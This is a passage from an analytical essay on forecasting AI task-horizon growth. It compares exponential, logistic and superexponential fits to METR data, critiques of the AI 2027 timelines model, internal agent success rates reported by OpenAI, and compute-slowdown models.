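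METR chose not to fit a double exponential, because with so few AI models an extra parameter was more likely to fit noise than to improve predictions. A double exponential can also approximate a plain exponential arbitrarily closely, so it would never fit the data worse.

METR left out the logistic curve for a different reason. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, as the table shows, and METR saw no sign of slowing. METR explains that when a logistic curve is fitted to only its early part, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

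One check in the paper does support a single exponential. METR first measured models from 2023 onwards on tasks of a minute or longer, then built shorter tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. The line through the newer models, extended backwards, came close to the older models' results. A line through the 2024 models alone was about twice as steep, and METR did not trust it for extrapolation.

The remaining option is the two-speed curve. METR recommended formally testing for a change in slope if growth stayed fast. Growth did stay fast, and a curve that bends somewhere in 2024 now fits the whole record better than a single line, though this doesn't show whether the new pace will last.

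### The case for leveling off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025 and found an inflection point on June 6, 2025. They consider both this curve and continued exponential growth plausible.

Ge and colleagues' curve came much closer to the measured horizons than METR's exponential did, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured the errors in plain time units, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In time units, a 50% error is a couple of minutes for the first GPT-4 and over an hour for GPT-5, so errors on the last few models make up nearly all of the average. Ge and colleagues warn that the two curves are not directly comparable, because each minimizes a different kind of error.

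Later models have also exceeded the ceiling implied by the fitted logistic curve. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be no more than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released within days of the last model in the paper's data, passed that length. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same month as the paper, and the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours.

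Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which holds up better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base language model and one for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before answering. The base curve passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The product can keep looking exponential as long as new technologies arrive, because growth from each new technology speeds up as growth from the previous one slows.

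They proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. In this version, growth is exponential at first, slows each time one of the curves flattens, and stops after the last one does. Growth in METR's record has instead sped up since 2024. The fitted model can fit this speed-up only because its reasoning term switches on partway through. METR's newest results showed no slowdown five months after the second inflection date, although that is little time to notice one.

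### The infinite-horizon argument

There is also an argument, which doesn't depend on curve fitting, that the curve must eventually steepen. Suppose a future AI has at least a 50% chance of success on every task that expert humans can do, however long. Its 50% horizon is infinite, because its success rate doesn't drop below 50% at any task length. An exponential, however, is finite on every date. METR concludes that if anyone ever builds such a system, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential, with an asymptote on the date the system arrives. An infinite horizon here means only that task length no longer limits the system, not that its ability is unlimited.

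*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that an agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes can keep going indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the one before. The post also argues that agents have already entered this phase on software tasks whose results are easy to check.

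Suppose, in a toy model, that an agent makes one serious mistake per hour of human-equivalent work and repairs most of them. If it leaves a share u unrepaired, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−u × t), and its 50% horizon is 0.69/u hours. The horizon is about seven hours if 10% of mistakes go unrepaired and 69 hours if 1% do. It is infinite only if the agent repairs every mistake.

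If agents improve so that the share of errors they fail to repair halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months and never becomes infinite. If the share starts at 10% and drops by one percentage point a month, the horizon is 14 hours after five months, 69 hours after nine and infinite after ten. Better error recovery could produce either pattern. The superexponential curve requires the share to be on course to reach zero on a definite date, and METR's record so far looks more like steady halving.

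Some people doubt that an AI's horizon can become infinite. A reader on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon might reach a thousand or ten thousand years and still be finite. A more technical objection is that METR measures the horizon at a fixed success rate, so the horizon stays finite as long as success keeps falling with task length. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, and when METR applied its method to its own human test-takers, their horizon was about an hour and a half. METR considers that figure too low, because its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks. Even so, an AI that merely matched skilled people would probably have a finite horizon by this measure.

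I think the bigger weakness for a forecaster is timing.

The argument implies that the curve must steepen before such a system arrives, but the steepening could begin next year or in 2035. An exponential with four-month doublings would go from 12 hours in February 2026 to 80,000 hours, a whole human career, by about mid-2030 without steepening. The asymptote also falls on the date the system arrives, so using it to predict that date is circular. For the next two or three years, the argument justifies little more than giving superexponential curves some weight.

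### The AI 2027 curve

The most disputed use of a superexponential curve is in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The forecast estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, far faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's trend, starting from Claude Sonnet 3.7's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In the superexponential case, which got nearly half the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

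Their two main reasons were that growth seemed to have sped up in 2024 and that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They added that the second reason might not apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

Shrinking doubling times bring distant thresholds much closer. Lifland's central threshold was ten working years, or about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. Reaching it takes just over six years if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but three years if each doubling after the first is 10% shorter than the one before.

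titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique. Lifland and Jurkovic had described the curve in words, and titotal worked out the formula and found the infinity. It comes after T/a months, which is 45 months with their central values, or around the end of 2028. For 2030 the formula gives a complex number. The date of infinity also doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold: a model that began at a nanosecond would still pass a trillion years on schedule.

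As titotal accepted, a curve with an absurd endpoint can still be a fair approximation before it gets there. The main complaint was that none of the arguments supported this curve in particular. Infinitely many curves are faster than exponential, and a recent speed-up is weak evidence for any one of them. The 10% was also fixed, with no range around it, even though it was among the model's most influential settings.

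Lifland answered the point about tiny starting horizons by saying that the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance of superexponential growth. That is reasonable, but it means the original model lacked a link between the two. The May 2025 update added one, making superexponential growth more likely to begin as the horizon rises, which delayed the median date in the trend-extension model by five months. Replacing the fixed 10% with a range delayed it by another month. Together with other changes, mostly to how research effort turns into progress, these moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029.

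AI Futures Project later withdrew a supporting argument too. It had suggested that shrinking delays between training a model and releasing it made the true trend more superexponential, but titotal showed that the correction would, if anything, make recent growth slower. The group wrote in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that some of the criticisms had helped it develop a heavily restructured replacement, which it released in December 2025. According to a commenter on titotal's post, the new model still depends crucially on how much easier each doubling gets.

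METR's measurements could not have quickly settled which curve fits the trend. Nine months after Sonnet 3.7, the superexponential curve implies an 80% horizon of 65 minutes, and a constant 4.5-month doubling time implies 60. METR measured 42 minutes for Opus 4.5, so both predictions were somewhat too high, and the five-minute difference between them is far smaller than the measurement error. By December 2026 the superexponential curve should reach about 21 hours and the other about 7, so they are only now far enough apart to test.

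### How little the data settle

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) tested the choice of curve more systematically. Like Nguyen and Fithian, Moss scored the AIs' abilities with item-response theory. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans need, plus a random amount, because some one-hour tasks are much harder for AI than others. Ability follows one of four paths over time: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law, or an S-curve that levels off.

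All four curves fitted the TH1.1 data up to December 2025 about equally well. Each curve's predicted success rates had an average squared error of 0.067, and a test on held-out data barely separated them. However, their crossing dates for the 50% horizon were far apart.

| Path of ability | Passes one month (95% interval) | Passes 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
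| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Excluding the S-curve, the choice of curve moves the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by two and a half years. The dates look late compared with the earlier examples, probably because Moss counts a month as about 720 round-the-clock hours instead of 167 working hours. With a working month, the straight-line date would be about nine months earlier.

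Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law could have been subexponential or superexponential, and the fit was slightly superexponential.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the early years badly. Moss refitted them to the full record and they still fit almost equally well, although none of the smooth curves fit a kink in 2024 well. Moss wanted to try a line whose slope changes near the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but did not. The intervals in the table are also too narrow, as Moss says, because the model treats the human times as exact.

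The post's other finding concerns 80% horizons, and it holds up less well. If an agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, 97% on an easy task of the same length and 30% on a hard one, its chance on one picked at random is 69%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. Moss found that difficulty varies so widely that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. For Sonnet 3.7, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and only 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen ones. METR had published 15 minutes, so Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten.

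Kwa answered that METR's method already accounts for most of this spread. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, and the hard ones make the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss then agreed that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as the one for average tasks. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's from a similar model. Barry suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) likewise suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be raised by about 20%. A tenfold overstatement therefore seems unlikely. Even if Moss is right, the dates on the straight-line path move by only 1.7 years, because every model's horizon shrinks by a similar factor.

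### When equal multiples are not equal steps

All these curves describe the horizon in human hours, and a doubling in hours is a smaller gain in ability in Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, between 2 and 30 minutes, than elsewhere. They found that stretch by refitting METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their simpler model is:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is an AI's ability, t is how long the task takes a human, f converts that time into difficulty, and β sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. In METR's formula, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a *spline*, a flexible smooth curve, with the only constraint on its shape being that longer tasks never become easier.

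In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa agrees that a spline would be better in principle, but says that METR has too few tasks to estimate many more parameters. METR tried fitting a separate spline for each AI, which brought no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian used one spline for all 26 AIs, so every AI's results helped determine its shape. To test it, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both of their models beat the best version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because they predicted better for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest AIs.

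An AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which difficulty equals its ability. Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Suppose ability rises by one unit every four months, and each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds a quarter of a unit. The horizon would double every month between 2 and 30 minutes, and every four months outside that range. On METR's chart this would look like a burst of superexponential growth, even though ability rose steadily.

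That may explain part of the bend in 2024, but not the exponential growth itself, which Nguyen and Fithian accept. The flat stretch is not obvious by eye, since Moss had also compared task length with difficulty and judged a straight line good enough. Still, allowing for the flat stretch improves predictions on hidden tasks.

Their conversion from time to difficulty also makes the infinite-horizon argument testable. If each doubling is easier than the last, f flattens out for long tasks. If every doubling beyond a working month added 10% less difficulty than the one before, the total difficulty beyond that point would be finite, and an AI with steadily rising ability would reach an infinite horizon on a definite date. If long tasks instead brought new kinds of difficulty, f would get steeper, and the horizon would grow more slowly even if ability kept rising at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian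 consider both shapes possible, and their data stop well short of the working month at which many forecasts begin.

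## What has been observed inside AI companies

All the curves so far are based on benchmarks, whose tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to score. AI companies can also watch agents attempt their staff's real work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published evidence of this kind, which suggests that horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. That same autumn, METR spent eleven weeks studying the pace of progress at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

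### Agents on OpenAI's and Google's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) covers how heavily the company's researchers use coding agents, how they spend their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. The most useful figures for a forecaster are the success rates on research tasks that staff delegated to agents. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need for each task, grouped the tasks by that time, and estimated the share that agents completed without human intervention. A task presumably counted as a failure if a researcher had to step in, even if the final result was good.

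EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two groups of tasks. The horizons in the table come from fitting METR's logistic curve to those two rates, with each group placed at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
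| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, not much slower than the recent benchmark pace. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because success fell more gradually with task length in October than in March. But the 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in either group. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes, and if it had been 36%, the horizon would be 13 minutes. In both cases, the 50% horizon would still be about 2.2 hours.

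Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. On October's curve, a gap that large corresponds to a 40-fold difference in task length. Some of the gap may exist because the coding tasks were longer, but a single horizon for "research at OpenAI" still averages over very different abilities.

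A shortage of computing power is unlikely to explain the failures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

A bigger problem is that the researchers chose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the 46% as a share of delegated tasks, so the figure excludes work that researchers thought too hard or vague to hand over. This makes the agents look better than they would on a random sample of research work. It can also hide progress, because researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder tasks. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

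Google has published less detail. Its safety report on the model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the two companies' data to challenge the best-known forecasts. He compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with the horizons predicted from benchmark scores. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times as long as the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

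Many recent models have no published METR horizon, so Naam used estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The best ECI scores have risen roughly in straight lines, while horizons have grown exponentially, so each additional ECI point corresponds to multiplying the horizon by a fixed factor. A forecaster can estimate that factor from models that have both measurements, then use it to convert any other model's ECI score into a horizon. For example, if scores rise by 15 points a year and horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to five points.

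Naam's ratios compare different things. The 33 and 41 are "model-matched", meaning that the ECI score and the internal horizon belong to the same model. Naam also converts the score of the best model available on September 1 into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by the two success rates in the table.

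The larger ratios are about four times the model-matched ones, probably because they also include the difference between the best model and the models the companies had measured. The 33 and 41 are better measures of how far benchmarks overstate performance on real work. Naam also compared the internal horizons with the original *AI 2027* scenario and got ratios of 111 and 114. Those ratios test the scenario's growth curve as well as its benchmark.

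Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they choose tidier tasks than people face at work. He says METR understands this and is working on it. He also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

### How much of the gap is real

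Naam's post discusses three objections: ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the companies' tasks may be impossible.

Errors in ECI scores are too small to produce a 33-fold gap. At five points per doubling, the error would have to be about 25 points. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, runs only from 151.5 to 158.4. The conversion into hours is less certain, because METR's older suite gave unreliable horizons for the strongest models. But GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon on TH2, a work week of 40 hours, allows a rough check without ECI. If the model's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as is usual, it is 7 to 10 hours. That is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the gap is about the same size without ECI. By this check, 26.7 hours looks too long for GPT-6 Astra, though a stronger model might reach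 it.

If Anthropic had the best model on September 1, its lead could explain some of the 133-fold ratio, but not the 33-fold ratio, which compares only OpenAI's models. A lead would still matter for forecasting when the first advanced-planning system will appear, since a single company could build it. Naam could not test for a lead because Anthropic has not published comparable success rates for its own work, and he criticizes the company for that.

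The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR checks that people can do most of its tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to implement an idea that nobody could make work, or to fix a fault using data the agent can't access. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the 46% and 35% success rates would rise to 57.5% and 44% on the possible tasks. October's implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44 minutes, which would reduce the gap by a factor of less than three.

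The effect on growth is larger. With the same fifth removed from both months, the 80% horizon rises from 19 minutes in March to 44 in October, doubling every six months instead of barely growing. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, agents can never exceed 80% on the full set, so the 80% horizon stays short even as they improve. OpenAI's figures don't show how many tasks were impossible. Agents completed 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those were impossible, but the share could be higher for other kinds of work. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening is therefore weaker than his evidence that it exists.

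METR and OpenAI also count different people's time. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates appear to refer to its own researchers, who know the code. On METR's repair jobs, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If the same were true at OpenAI, a task that takes a researcher 12 minutes would take one of METR's testers between one and three and a half hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. This correction is rough, because the repair jobs were few and may be unusual. Still, much of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI count hours, and the rest from messier work and stricter rules about human help.

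### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR sent staff to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

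METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. It uses item-response theory, so not every model has to take every test. Few tests link the internal and public scores, so they are not directly comparable. To check whether progress has sped up, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second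 slope by the first.

METR's central estimate of that ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

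METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this was to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and describe which important evidence was missing. The removed evidence may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

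Anthropic's public statements show how much a company's wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

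The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), crossing it requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

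### A steeper slope or a one-off jump

A ratio of slopes can be misleading if Anthropic made one large leap and then returned to its old pace, because a straight line drawn through the leap would still look steep. The distinction matters for forecasting because a leap brings every future crossing date forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope shortens every later doubling.

Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, is the obvious candidate for a leap because it scored much higher than Anthropic's earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace. METR also had scores for newer, unreleased models, which Mowshowitz argues rule out that reading. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

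dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a leap at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from the new model, gives 1.69. dprkay agrees that a leap alone does not fit, and suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached about double. These lines pass through few points with wide error bars. Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models, in which case they add little independent evidence.

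On balance, the data suggest a steeper slope, probably with a jump as well, but the cause is less clear. Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry when reasoning models arrived in 2024, with a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this by speeding up research, so a new training method can produce both changes without their help.

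In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have reached the same stage as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Each company's pace has therefore doubled once, and the industry's best models are not improving four times as fast as they did before 2024. On this reading, large-scale reasoning training explains both speed-ups, and Anthropic's should not be expected to compound.

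The ratio of 1.4 for all developers fits this account fairly well, since OpenAI's faster period takes up much of METR's baseline. But METR's judgment that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration counts against it. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but its reasons are redacted. dprkay notes that, of the eleven interviewed researchers quoted in the assessment, two named hiring as the largest factor or one of the largest, and another favored a non-AI factor whose name Anthropic redacted.

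### Level and growth in a forecast

The evidence from OpenAI and Google is mainly about how long the task horizon is, while METR's assessment is about how fast it is growing. Both can be right, because a model may be weak at messy work and still be improving quickly, and because METR's estimate is explicitly about well-specified tasks.

The crossing date depends heavily on whether the threshold refers to benchmark tasks or to company work. The table uses a threshold of one working month (167 hours) and starts from autumn 2026. The two-month doubling time shows what would happen if progress with a four-month doubling time became twice as fast.

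| Starting level | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 2 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 50% horizon, 40 hours | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2027 |
| OpenAI's implied 50% horizon, 2.2 hours | 6.2 | late 2028 | late 2027 |
| OpenAI's 80% horizon, 12 minutes | 9.7 | early 2030 | mid-2028 |

If task horizons double every four months, the choice of starting level moves the forecast date by up to two and a half years. If OpenAI's hours measure how long tasks take people who already know the project, a month of such work is a harder goal than a month on METR's scale. A forecaster who starts from OpenAI's figures should therefore not automatically keep a threshold chosen for METR's tasks.

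Nobody has yet seen horizons double every two months for long. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon took about five months to double between March and October, so that period covers little more than one doubling. Anthropic's ratio of 1.9 would support the two-month column only if the best models across the industry improved at that rate, if AECI points kept the same relation to task length, and if the gains carried over from well-specified tasks to the work researchers delegate.

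## Causal models of a trend break

Horizons could keep doubling every four months, speed up to every two, or slow back down to every seven. A fitted curve gives no way to choose between these outcomes, because its only explanatory variable is the date. AI models improve because companies buy more chips, researchers find better methods and, lately, AI agents do some of the research. A curve summarizes these causes well while each keeps growing at its usual rate. When one changes pace, the curve keeps its old slope until enough new models reveal the error, and METR's chart gains only a few record-setting models a year.

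A causal model predicts task horizons from inputs instead of from the date. Some inputs are easier to foresee than capabilities because companies plan their chip purchases years ahead. But the forecaster has to specify how each input lengthens horizons, and the main models differ on this.

### If the growth of computing power slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in the growth of compute, the computing power that goes into building AI, would affect horizons. Both compute and horizons grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, but compute may not keep growing that fast through 2030.

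Their first equation makes the horizon depend on *effective compute*:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% horizon, C is the compute that goes into training the model, and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice the compute. The second equation, which comes from the economics of innovation, describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

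E is the compute used for experiments. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Dividing both sides by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Suppose E grows steadily. If A lags behind, the fraction rises and A grows faster, and if A gets ahead, the fraction falls and A grows more slowly. A's growth rate therefore settles at λ/β times E's, which takes only months with compute growing as fast as it does now.

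The horizon grows with both training compute and algorithms:

horizon growth = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a company's research compute, so C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. The equation then becomes:

horizon growth = ε × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

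Horizon growth and compute growth were both steady from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant over those years. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, which lengthens the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

Another way to check whether ε is constant is to compare models that have the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If it is, their horizons plotted against compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 suit this test because each comes in several sizes. Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. One shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the model families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

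The largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest ones short of data. Correcting for that raised the figure to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covered only two model families and some curvature remained.

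The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as The Information reported them in September 2025. In the forecast, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. As a result, AI systems reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success about seven years later than on the simple trend.

The delay is longer at 80% because more doublings remain when the slowdown starts. Suppose compute growth drops to a third of its previous rate, so that each doubling takes 21 months instead of seven. A milestone with three doublings left arrives three and a half years late, while one with six left arrives seven years late. Curvature lengthens the delay further. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε decline as compute grew, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

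These dates already look too late. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, they would have reached a working week in early 2028, but GPT-6 Astra had already reached that length by November 2026, though on a different task suite. If horizons double every four months from that level, the best models will pass a working month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. By January 2028, they would still be about two doublings short of a working year. If those two doublings took eight months each, the models would reach a working year in mid-2029 instead of late 2028, a delay of roughly nine months. A slowdown in 2028 therefore matters most to forecasters who use very long thresholds or start from the much shorter horizons on companies' own work.

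### Where better algorithms come from

Whitfill and colleagues' second equation has no term for researchers. In the model, algorithms improve only through experimental compute, so only more chips can speed them up. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve the algorithms, the better algorithms make better AI researchers, and progress accelerates on a fixed stock of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their model holds only until such a process begins.

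They also added human researchers to the equation. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, but the equation includes only human staff, and AI labor can grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data that bear on this assumption. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan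 thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so on their estimate algorithms account for a little under half of the growth in effective compute. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share higher, at perhaps 60% to 80%.

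A large share of progress from algorithms doesn't refute the slowdown model, because in that model algorithmic progress comes from compute. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A company could need a huge number of chips for the research behind its best model, even if it trained that model on a modest budget.

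Progress that speeds up without faster compute growth is the stronger evidence against the model, and METR concluded that this had happened at Anthropic. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. Horizons grew faster in the same period. Chip sales are only a rough guide to one company's research compute, because most buyers are not training frontier models and companies can move chips from serving customers to research. Still, strict proportionality fits the record since 2024 much less well than the earlier record.

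### A temporary boost from reinforcement learning

The speed-up of 2024 coincided with the first reasoning models, and 机器之心's account of Kaplan's data shows that little of it came from pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's AECI. o3 scored 149 with a barely lower loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss than all three but scored only 137.

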